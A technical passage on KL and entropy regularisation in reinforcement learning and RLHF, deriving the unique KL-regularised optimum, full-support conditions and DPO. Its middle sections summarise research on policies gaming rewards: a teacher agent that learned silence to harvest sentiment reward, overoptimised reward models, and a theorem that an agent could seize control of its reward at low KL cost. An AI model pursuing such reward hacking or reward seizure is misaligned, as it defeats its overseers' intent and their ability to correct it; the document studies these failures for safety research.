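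In a simulated walking task, a two-legged robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, collecting entropy bonuses until the time limit. Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One subtracts a running average from the bonus, and the other removes entropy from the reward but keeps it in the policy update. Both worked on the chain. KL to the uniform policy would also remove the incentive to prolong the episode there, because it subtracts ln 2 from the bonus, so the reward for each step is again at most −0.05.

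The reward can cause the same problem, because preference data do not determine its additive constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this constant can change which policies are optimal, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that it can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. One solution is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in a state with zero reward, and to include such steps in the training data. This fixes the constant but assumes that people also value the time after the end at zero.

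For language models, negative entropy and KL to the uniform policy can differ by a large constant per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. Suppose a model has an average entropy of 1 nat per token and λ = 0.01. Then 100 extra tokens raise the score by 1 under an entropy bonus and lower it by 9.8 under KL to a policy that chooses each token uniformly. The score falls because that policy makes any particular long response far less likely than a short one. A policy that chooses uniformly among whole responses would add the same constant for every response, so the constant would not affect length.

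Requiring the penalty to be zero at the reference policy in every state fixes the constant. Extra tokens then add no penalty if the policy chooses them with the reference probabilities, and the improvement bound holds for the total penalty. If the penalty at the reference policy were c per step, the bound would be weaker by λc times the expected length of the reference policy's episodes.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, note that a model can increase its entropy bonus by writing longer responses, and that a reference policy counteracts this. They therefore divided the entropy term by response length when training models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, but training was still unstable. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, all three models overoptimised the learned reward, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model did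 no better than its starting point even at lower rates. They ran each setting only once, but the result fits the analysis above, because correcting for length does not place the penalty's minimum at the starting policy.

Penalising entropy has the opposite effect and shortens responses. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) used the negative of the total token entropy as the only reward, with no KL penalty. For Qwen3-8B, average response length fell from 4,092 to 3,344 tokens by the point of highest accuracy. Accuracy rose from 1% to 34%, largely because more answers fitted within the 4,096-token limit. The policy collapsed with further training. This reward has a degenerate optimum, since a response that ends immediately with certainty has zero entropy and so receives the maximum reward.

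Removing the KL penalty can also lengthen responses even when the objective has no entropy term. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of machine translation, responses first became shorter and then tended to grow longer. Much of the improvement in translation came before they grew.

An entropy bonus can also do more harm in longer responses even when it doesn't reward length. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, added entropy to the training loss at each token instead of to the reward, so adding a constant to the entropy would not change the gradient. On an arithmetic puzzle, their strongest setting lowered accuracy by 30 points when responses were limited to 32 tokens, and from 64% to about zero when the limit was 512. They attribute this to the bonus moving probability onto unsuitable tokens in a vocabulary of about 150,000. If the chance of such a token is 0.001 at each step, a response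 of 4,096 tokens has less than a 2% chance of avoiding them all.

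## Why the reference policy must give every action some probability

If the regulariser ω is the KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref), it is finite and continuous on the whole policy set Π exactly when π_ref has full support, meaning that it gives every action in every state a positive probability. If π_ref gives an action zero probability in some state, a best policy still exists, but it can never take that action there, however high the reward. A tiny positive probability meets the condition but may discourage an action very little, which is the basis of a safety objection to KL penalties.

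### Finite and continuous exactly when no probability is zero

For one prompt and finitely many responses, each term of the KL divergence can be split in two:

π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = π(y) ln π(y) − π(y) ln π_ref(y).

The function x ln x is undefined at x = 0, but it approaches 0 as x does. It is −0.046 at x = 0.01 and −0.0009 at x = 0.0001. The convention 0 ln 0 = 0 therefore makes π(y) ln π(y) continuous for all probabilities from 0 to 1. The other part of each term is π(y) times the constant ln π_ref(y), which is finite if π_ref(y) is positive. If π_ref has full support, every term is finite and continuous, and so is their sum.

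If π_ref gives response C zero probability, the KL penalty is infinite for every policy that gives C positive probability, so the penalty is not finite on all of Π. It is also discontinuous at π_ref, because moving a billionth of the probability from response A to C barely changes the policy but raises the penalty from zero to infinity.

Giving every response some probability also limits the KL to at most ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability in the reference policy. The argument is the same one that limits it to ln 10 in the three-response example. A policy reaches this maximum if it always gives the response that is least likely under the reference policy. The maximum is lowest when the reference policy is uniform, because p_min cannot exceed one over the number of responses.

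This continuity holds for a fixed reference. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information* proves the same result and notes that KL is never continuous in both distributions at once. In its example with two outcomes, the policy gives the rarer one a probability of 1/n and the reference gives it 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, both distributions' probability of the other outcome approaches 1, yet the KL between them approaches ln 2, about 0.69, instead of zero. The reference always has full support, but its smallest probability shrinks much faster than the policy's. If a scheme keeps replacing its reference, the penalty can therefore lack a bound that holds across all rounds, even if every reference has full support.

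### What a zero in the reference does

Suppose the reference in the example is (2/3, 1/3, 0), with rewards 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C and λ = 1. Only policies that never answer C have finite scores, and they form one edge of the triangle. This edge is closed, and the reference has full support on it. The KL is finite, continuous and strictly convex there, so there is exactly one best policy. It is about (0.42, 0.58, 0), with a return of 0.58 and a score of 0.45.

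Raising the reward of C from 2 to 2,000 changes nothing. The penalty is an ordinary KL on the edge where C has zero probability, and it is infinite everywhere else. The reference therefore imposes a hard constraint, although the objective looks like a trade-off that λ controls. A best policy exists with or without full support, because the existence proof requires only that KL be lower semicontinuous, which it is for any reference, and finite somewhere, which it is at π_ref itself.

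This explains why some published conditions require the reference policy to give every action some probability, while others only require it to give some probability to every action that the policies under consideration might take. When the reference excludes some actions, the weaker condition amounts to considering only policies that also exclude them, which lie on the edge of the probability simplex.

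The constraint is a problem if nobody intended it. Reducing λ normally brings the optimum's return closer to the highest possible value, but here it approaches 1, the reward of B, instead of 2. Perlaza and colleagues prove a general version of this result for choosing among models by their error on data. As λ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the models with the lowest error if and only if the reference is "coherent", meaning that it gives positive probability to the set of models within any margin of the lowest error, however small. With finitely many responses, the reference must therefore give positive probability to at least one of the best.

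Perlaza and colleagues also prove that, for every λ, the optimal policy gives zero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference. If a policy gives no probability to a response that the reference allows, moving a small probability ε to that response changes the return by at most a multiple of ε, if rewards are finite. It also lowers the penalty by roughly ε ln(1/ε), which is larger than any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough. The change therefore improves the policy, so the original was not optimal.

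A zero in the reference policy can still make a problem ill defined if the set of allowed policies is smaller than Π. For example, if the reference gives C zero probability but a rule requires every policy to answer C at least 1% of the time, every allowed policy scores minus infinity. The same happens with softmax policies, because finite logits give every response a positive probability. The problem on Π still has a unique solution, but no softmax policy with finite logits can reach it. A programmer who wants to exclude C must remove it from the policy as well as from the reference. The section on language-model training discusses this problem for masks and truncated sampling.

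### How small a probability can be

Now suppose the reference gives C a probability of one in a million and splits the rest two to one between A and B. The reference then has full support, and the KL cannot exceed ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. The table shows how often the optimal policy answers C at λ = 1, when A and B keep their rewards of 0 and 1. It uses the formula derived in the next section, where the optimal probability of each response y is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

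| Reward of C | Reference gives C zero | Reference gives C one in a million | Reference gives C one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.0005% | 34% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| 14 | 0 | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 16 | 0 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Always giving a response with reference probability p incurs a penalty of λ ln(1/p), which grows slowly as p falls. At λ = 1, the penalty is 13.8 for a probability of one in a million and 27.6 for one in a trillion. A one-in-a-million probability therefore has almost the same effect as zero when the reward is 2, but almost no effect when the reward is 20. At λ = 0.05, the penalty for always giving the one-in-a-million response is only 0.69 units of reward.

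A similar calculation applies to any set of responses, such as all those that contain a threat. Suppose that the reference produces them with total probability q and the policy with probability p. Grouping responses into two classes cannot increase the KL, and it follows that

p ≤ [KL(π‖π_ref) + ln 2]/ln(1/q).

If q is one in a million, a policy at 1 nat from the reference produces such responses at most 12% of the time. At 8 nats, the level in one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the limit is 63%. Full support therefore determines whether the problem is well defined, but how well the penalty restrains the policy depends on how small the reference's smallest probabilities are.

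### Mixing in a little of the uniform policy

A simple way to remove unintended zeros is to replace π_ref by

π_mix = (1 − ε)π_ref + ε × uniform,

where ε is a small positive number. With |A| actions, every action then has a probability of at least ε/|A|, so the KL never exceeds ln(|A|/ε). Since π_mix(y) is never less than (1 − ε)π_ref(y), the penalty rises by at most a small constant:

KL(π‖π_mix) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln[1/(1 − ε)].

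With ε = 0.01, the constant is about 0.01 nats. The original reference no longer has zero penalty, so the optimum's return may fall below J(π_ref), but by at most λ times this constant.

In the example, mixing in 1% of the uniform policy changes (2/3, 1/3, 0) to about (0.663, 0.333, 0.003). With rewards 0, 1 and 2, the best policy then gives C a probability of 1.5%. If the reward for C is 20, that probability is close to 1. Mixing is therefore the wrong repair if the zero was deliberate, because it replaces a ban on C with a penalty of at most ln 300, or 5.7 nats.

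For text with ε = 0.01, the constant is 0.01 nats at any length if the mixing applies to whole responses, but 0.01 nats per token if it applies to each token. That adds up to 0.24 nats for 24 tokens and 10 nats for 1,000. Token-level mixing also puts random tokens into the reference. If all rewards are equal, the optimum equals the reference, so about one token in a hundred would be random. A sensible ε for token-level mixing is therefore much smaller than one divided by the response length.

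### When the reference imitates someone trusted

A developer may use a reference policy because it resembles people whose conduct is acceptable, hoping that a policy close to the reference will also act like those people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this hope fails when the reference is a predictive model of the trusted people. Such a model gives some probability to acts that they would never perform, because its data cannot rule those acts out, and reinforcement learning can then increase that probability.

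The reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) could be a model's prediction of how a trusted person would answer. Suppose the model considers two policies equally likely for that person, (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its prediction is their average, which is the reference. With rewards 0, 1 and 2, the best policy is (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), and its KL from the reference is only 0.30. But if the person's actual policy is (0.7, 0.3, 0), the KL of the best policy from theirs is infinite, because they never answer C.

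Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues states that, for a trusted policy π_trust and any ε > 0, KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_trust‖π_ref) can both be at most ε while KL(π‖π_trust) is infinite. The proof needs only one act, which π_trust never performs and which π and π_ref both perform with probability ε/2, for ε up to 1. KL(π‖π_ref) is zero because π and π_ref are the same policy. KL(π_trust‖π_ref) is ln[1/(1 − ε/2)], which is below ε. KL(π‖π_trust) is infinite because π sometimes does what π_trust never does.

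Repairing the reference policy by mixing it with a uniform one is another example. The KL divergence of the original reference (2/3, 1/3, 0) from the mixture is only 0.003, but the divergence of the mixture from the original is infinite because the mixture gives some probability to the third action, which has zero probability under the original.

Training on demonstrations controls KL(π_trust‖π_ref), which penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to what people do, but only lightly for giving some probability to what they never do. A safety guarantee needs the divergence in the other direction, from the learned policy to the expert. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations allow a designer to estimate the divergence from the expert to the learned policy, but not the reverse, which requires access to the expert's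 actual probabilities.

### How cheap a bad policy can be

Proposition 1 leaves open how much probability an imitator gives to harmful behaviour. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues gives a lower bound on this probability for an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction. This method predicts with every computable model of the data, giving each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits and updating the weights by Bayes' rule. The setting is a single unbroken lifetime in which trusted humans choose the first actions and the agent chooses the rest.

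Suppose that something happens for the first time, an event E. The theorem states that some policy then achieves nearly the highest possible expected utility at a limited KL from the imitator. The argument has four steps:

1. For each program that predicts the humans, construct another that makes the same predictions until E occurs and afterwards predicts a policy that maximises the utility function.
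2. The new program is longer by at most Δ bits. Here Δ is the length of code needed to describe E, the utility function and a number that encodes the target value, plus a small constant. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Both programs predict identically until E occurs, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E occurs, programs that predict the maximising policy hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore makes every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times as likely as the maximising policy does, and the KL is at most Δ ln 2 nats.

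The theorem states a looser bound, Δ/ln 2. Neither bound depends on the length of the agent's remaining life or on the amount of training data. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the maximising policy would incur a total penalty of at most 693 nats. Over a million actions, that is less than a thousandth of a nat per action. The agent can also imitate the humans without penalty until E occurs, and switch afterwards.

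More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Proposition 2 shows that this happens extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event that will occur but has not yet done so grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "step T arrives", since there are always later step numbers with very short descriptions, such as a power of a power of ten.

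The theorem concerns a limit on total KL, but it also has consequences for the penalised objective J − λKL. Switching to the maximising policy raises this objective if the extra reward exceeds λΔ ln 2, which is about 69 when Δ = 1,000 and λ = 0.1. An undiscounted gain of 0.01 per step would exceed this after about 7,000 steps. In a shorter episode, switching would lower the objective.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, and that an agent capable of nearly maximal reward might get it by taking control of how its reward is set. Their theorem would be good news if the reward were perfect, because high reward is not harmful in itself.

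### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a separate sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

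They first tried the usual per-token penalty but could not find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and with a stronger penalty it learned nothing. They therefore built a policy that mixes a learned distribution with the reference to keep each episode within a fixed KL budget. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. They discarded one of the four because its agent gained much less reward than the others.

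With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. Silence from the teacher led to silence from the student, and each empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the transcript. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but could not sustain it as reliably.

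GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the 20-nat teacher better than the original model in 11.3% of comparisons, the 10-nat teacher better than the original in 15.3%, and the 20-nat teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 17.7%. It rated the 20-nat teacher more complex or unpredictable than the original in only 4%.

When the researchers doubled the transcript length but kept the total KL budget the same, the KL per token fell. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low average KL per token is therefore weak evidence that a policy has stayed close to its reference, because a few tokens with high KL can change everything that follows.

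Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent was further from human conversation than from Mixtral. If a policy always shows a behaviour that a source shows with probability q, its KL from that source is at least ln(1/q). Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, an always silent agent can be within 10 nats of a source only if at least one in 22,000 of the source's conversations contains a persistently silent teacher. They find such a high frequency implausible for Mixtral's training data. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because the 10-nat agents were not always silent. For the 20-nat agents, which were more consistently silent, the threshold is one conversation in 485 million, and nobody has measured the true frequency.

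### How far the objection depends on Bayesian imitation

Proposition 1 holds for any reference policy, Bayesian or not, that gives positive probability to an act the trusted person never performs. A model with a softmax output gives positive probability to every possible response. This full support keeps the KL penalty finite, so it also allows the policy to depart from the trusted person's behaviour without an infinite penalty.

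Theorem 1's bound of Δ ln 2 nats depends on Solomonoff induction, which gives every program a positive weight set by its length. A trained network might not do the equivalent. It might give a harmful plan a probability of e^(−10,000), so that following the plan would incur a very large KL penalty even though its probability is above zero. Cohen and colleagues call their reliance on an unrealistic algorithm the main limitation of their negative results. They argue, however, that Solomonoff induction represents very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should cause concern about systems that come closer to it.

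The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a policy can adopt a simple, unhumanlike behaviour while its KL divergence from a network trained only to predict text stays within 20 nats. It does not show that a plan to seize control of a reward would have a similarly low divergence. Silence is easy to describe and easy to continue, and the researchers note that its simplicity did not come from its being optimal, as it would in the theory. They also consider Mixtral and their training too weak to test the theory directly. The general warning about predictive references is therefore well supported, but the claim that near-optimal and catastrophic policies have low divergence remains a theoretical result about an ideal imitator.

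A developer could instead test the reference model's behaviour and then treat it as the trusted policy. The KL divergence would then measure distance from the trusted policy, but testing gives little information about rare behaviour. If 10,000 sampled responses contain no example of some fault, its probability could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. At that probability, a policy could show the fault in every response with a KL divergence of 8.1 nats from the reference model.

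### A reference with deliberate zeros

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that is pessimistic about what the trusted person might do. It keeps a set of the most probable models, whose size depends on a threshold α, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In the example with two equally likely hypotheses, the average was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The pessimistic version is (0.5, 0.3, 0) if α is at most one half. These probabilities add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 the imitator asks a human for help.

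If the true model of the person is in the set, the pessimistic imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person's own policy does. Each probability ratio in the KL to the imitator is then at least as large as the matching ratio in the KL to the person, so a policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person. The imitator, which serves as the reference policy, gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so a policy with finite KL to it never does those things either. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times that model's prior weight.

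This proposal deliberately violates the full-support condition, which can make the original problem ill defined. If the models disagree enough, every action may have zero probability, and every policy that always acts then has an infinite penalty. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the agent to decline to act, ideally by asking for help. In their earlier work on this imitator, the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so that probability approaches zero.

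Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, so no experiment has tested the theory. A small ensemble of models could approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also accepts that staying close to human behaviour may limit what a superhuman system can achieve. In replies to a forum post about the paper, one commenter suggests that anyone able to extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The response is that reward may generalise further than behaviour, since a person might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never take. The paper's argument requires only that the reward sometimes fails, and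 a reward that is reliable for curing malaria may still be wrong about some easier way to score well.

Making the reward pessimistic instead would address the cause of that failure. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic, then trains policies with and without a KL penalty. The penalty made the policy much better with the ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one the policy did better without the penalty, even though it ended up far from the reference. If that result generalises, the reference's small probabilities matter less for safety, but dropping the penalty also removes its guarantee of a unique best policy.

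## KL divergence as the standard regulariser, with its unique optimum derived

If the regulariser ω is the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, a one-step problem with finitely many responses and finite rewards has exactly one optimal policy for every regularisation strength λ > 0. This policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward. A short identity proves this and gives the maximum value of the regularised objective.

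### KL is strictly convex in the policy

For a single prompt, each term of the KL divergence is π(y) ln π(y) minus π(y) ln π_ref(y). The second part is linear in π, so all the curvature comes from x ln x. Its second derivative is 1/x, which is positive for x > 0, so x ln x is strictly convex.

Two different policies with finite KL differ in the probability of at least one response. Let m be the policy halfway between them. For that response, x ln x at the midpoint is strictly below the average of its values at the two ends, and for every other response it is no higher than the average. Summing over responses shows that the KL of m is strictly below the average of the two KLs. The same argument works for any other mixture.

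The size of the gap has an exact formula:

½KL(π₁‖π_ref) + ½KL(π₂‖π_ref) − KL(m‖π_ref) = ½KL(π₁‖m) + ½KL(π₂‖m).

The right-hand side is positive unless π₁ and π₂ are identical, and it does not depend on the reference. In the three-response example, "always B" and "always C" have KLs of 1.20 and 2.30, which average 1.75. Choosing B and C equally often has a KL of 1.06, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, below that average.

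The return is linear in a one-step problem, so J(π) − λKL(π‖π_ref) is strictly concave and has at most one maximiser.

### The identity

Define the partition function

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

and the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every response that the reference allows,

r(y) = λ ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ ln Z.

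Next, subtract λ ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] from both sides, for an arbitrary policy π. The reference cancels on the right:

r(y) − λ ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = λ ln Z − λ ln[π(y)/π*(y)].

Averaging over responses drawn from π gives the identity

J(π) − λKL(π‖π_ref) = λ ln Z − λKL(π‖π*).

If π sometimes gives a response that the reference excludes, π* excludes it too, and both sides are minus infinity.

On the right-hand side, π appears only in KL(π‖π*), which is never negative and is zero only if π = π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the best score is λ ln Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this derivation. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes the formula for the best score to a 1975 duality result by Donsker and Varadhan.

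Fan derives the same policy by using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, r(y) − λ ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals λ ln Z for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the score. Ziegler and colleagues trained their models on this quantity as a modified reward.

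By the same identity, any policy π scores exactly λKL(π‖π*) below the optimum. Pinsker's inequality then implies that a policy whose score is within ε of the optimum is within √(ε/(2λ)) of π* in total variation distance. The even mixture in the example scores 0.008 below the optimum, so its distance from π* is at most 0.063. The actual distance is 0.055.

When there are many prompts, the objective is an average over them, and the formula applies to each prompt separately, with its own partition function Z(x). The objective does not determine the policy on prompts that never occur in training. The formula assumes that the policy's probabilities can be set freely for each prompt, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Training a network amounts to minimising KL(π‖π*), averaged over prompts, among the policies the network can represent, and this problem may have several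 solutions or none.

### The three responses solved

In the example, the reference is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and λ is 1. The products of reference probability and exp(r) are 0.6 for A, 0.3e = 0.815 for B and 0.1e² = 0.739 for C. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.154, gives π* = (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), with an expected reward of 1.06 and a KL of 0.30. The score is ln 2.154 = 0.77, in agreement with the identity.

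The same calculation for other values of λ gives:

| λ | Best policy | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Best score, λ ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.57, 0.31, 0.12) | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.52 |
| 1 | (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | (0.07, 0.27, 0.66) | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.77 |

Both limits follow from the odds between two responses, because Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

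π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/λ).

As λ grows, the exponential approaches 1 for every pair, so the optimum approaches the reference and the best score approaches the reference's return of 0.5. As λ approaches zero, the odds of any response against a better one approach zero. The optimum then approaches the reference restricted to the best responses that have positive probability under it, rescaled to sum to 1. If those responses have total probability q under the reference, the KL approaches ln(1/q). Here only C is best, so q = 0.1 and the KL approaches ln 10.

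### Why no response disappears

As the previous section showed, the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference allows, so the entries of 0.00 in the table are positive numbers rounded down. At λ = 0.1, the policy still answers A about once in 80 million attempts.

This happens because the penalty's derivative with respect to π(y), ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1, falls to minus infinity as π(y) approaches zero. If the slope is finite instead, the best policy can give an answer zero probability. For example, when the penalty is half the squared distance between the two policies, the best policy in the example at λ = 1 is (0, 0.1, 0.9), so A has zero probability.

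A developer therefore cannot use a finite negative reward to ban a response completely under a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response a probability of 0.1 and all other responses have equal rewards. To reduce that probability to one in a million, the harmful response's reward must be 11.6λ below the others. The probability is zero only if the reference probability is zero or the reward is negative infinity.

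### How the penalty became standard

The KL penalty came to language models from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They first trained a network to continue melodies or text encodings of molecules. They then used reinforcement learning to make the melodies follow rules of music theory and the molecules resemble drugs, with the original network as the reference policy.

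Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler method that adds only the logarithm of the reference probability to the reward. The objective is then linear in π, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. In the three-response example at λ = 1, the adjusted rewards are −0.51, −0.20 and −0.30, and the best policy always answers B. Also subtracting ln π(y) gives the KL penalty. This extra term rewards entropy and makes the objective strictly concave.

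Ziegler and colleagues followed this work in 2019, and noted that the penalty also acts as an entropy bonus. They used the formula for π* to check their training in a test with a known reward. They drew many continuations from the original model and weighted each by exp(r/λ) to estimate the optimal policy's expected reward. After two million training episodes, their learned policies earned well below this estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap. The same estimate was impractical at larger KL values because it would need far more samples. The optimum there favours responses that the original model rarely produces.

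They also found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. A given reward function and λ have only one optimum, and so only one optimal KL. Unless the reward models also differed between runs, at most one of the KL values could have been optimal. The objective having a unique optimum does not guarantee that training reaches it.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the penalty to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Their reference was a model trained on demonstrations, and they applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. The InstructGPT objective also contained a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, because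 reinforcement learning had worsened its results on public benchmarks. That term also depends on the policy, so the formula for π* does not generally give the optimum of the combined objective.

KL suited this work partly because, with a full-support reference, it meets every condition discussed so far. It is also easy to estimate. An exact calculation would require a sum over every possible response, but averaging ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses sampled from the current policy gives an unbiased estimate. Under a language model, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty also splits into one term per token, as the next section explains.

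### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/λ) in place of the likelihood. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's 2024 doctoral thesis, lists among its contributions a 2022 paper with Perez and Buckley titled *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Fan calls exp(r/λ) a pseudo-likelihood, since it need not be the probability of any observation. It is a true likelihood if r(y) is λ times the logarithm of the probability that a reader approves of y. The optimal policy is then the reference model's distribution over responses, conditional on the reader's approval.

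Successive updates accumulate, as they do in Bayesian inference. Suppose a developer finds the optimum at strength λ₁, makes it the new reference, and optimises the same reward again at strength λ₂. The exponents add, so the result is the optimum for the original reference at a strength λ given by

1/λ = 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂.

In the example, two rounds at λ = 1 give the same result as one round at λ = 0.5, and the probability of C rises from 0.34 to 0.66. A developer who resets the reference after each round therefore weakens the regularisation towards the original model, even if λ never changes.

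Zhao and colleagues use this rule to connect two stages in training reasoning models. A model first imitates worked solutions, then undergoes reinforcement learning with the imitator as the reference. They describe imitation as a KL-regularised problem for each token, with a reward of 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Ordinary imitation is then the limit as λ approaches zero, where the demonstrated token has probability 1. With such a reference, the second-stage penalty is infinite for every policy that departs from the demonstrations.

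The GIFT method keeps λ above zero in the first stage, which is the same as adding a constant to the logit of the demonstrated token. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 59.6% on six benchmarks, 4.5 points more than after ordinary imitation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 39.1%, up from 34.1%. This is good evidence for starting from a less concentrated policy, but weaker evidence about the penalty itself, because a policy that starts with more varied responses also explores more.

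### DPO inverts the formula

If a reward determines its best policy, the best policy should reveal something about the reward. The first step of the proof above already contains the inverse:

r(x, y) = λ ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ ln Z(x).

The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing it by assuming the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both rewards contain the same term λ ln Z(x), so it cancels from the difference.

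Applying the formula to the solved example gives log-ratios of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by ln Z. The differences between rewards are unchanged, so the log-ratios predict the same preferences as the rewards: a person would choose C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) treats the policy that it is training as if it were π*, and adjusts it until the predicted preferences fit the data. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

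−ln σ(λ ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − λ ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Direct preference optimization needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies the closed form of the KL-regularised optimum as the key idea behind the method.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, a task with a known reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL, beating even PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods have the same objective, so this result suggests that PPO optimised it imperfectly. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting.

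The inversion requires the reference to have full support. If the reference never gives response C, neither does π*, whatever C's reward. The ratio π*(C)/π_ref(C) is then 0/0, and the policy contains no information about C's reward. The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* requires λ to be positive and the reference to give every response to every prompt a probability above zero, conditions that the main text calls only "mild assumptions". Under these conditions, Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function equals λ ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for some policy π, up to a constant for each prompt. They also prove that only one choice of constants works, the one that makes every Z(x) equal 1.

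It follows that every policy with full support is the optimum for some reward. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) applies this to prompts. Adding an instruction such as "concise" or "empathetic" changes a model's response probabilities, and the formula assigns a reward to that change even though no training produced it. For each user, *EXACT* chooses the instructions whose implied reward best separates the responses the user preferred from those the user rejected.

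DPO can also lose the full-support optimum of the KL problem, because that optimum requires finite rewards and DPO does not enforce this condition. If people in the data always prefer C to A, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the two log-ratios grows, so no policy with full support minimises it. The best fit is an infinite difference in reward, which gives A zero probability. This is common because many datasets contain each pair of responses only once.

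### Several reference policies

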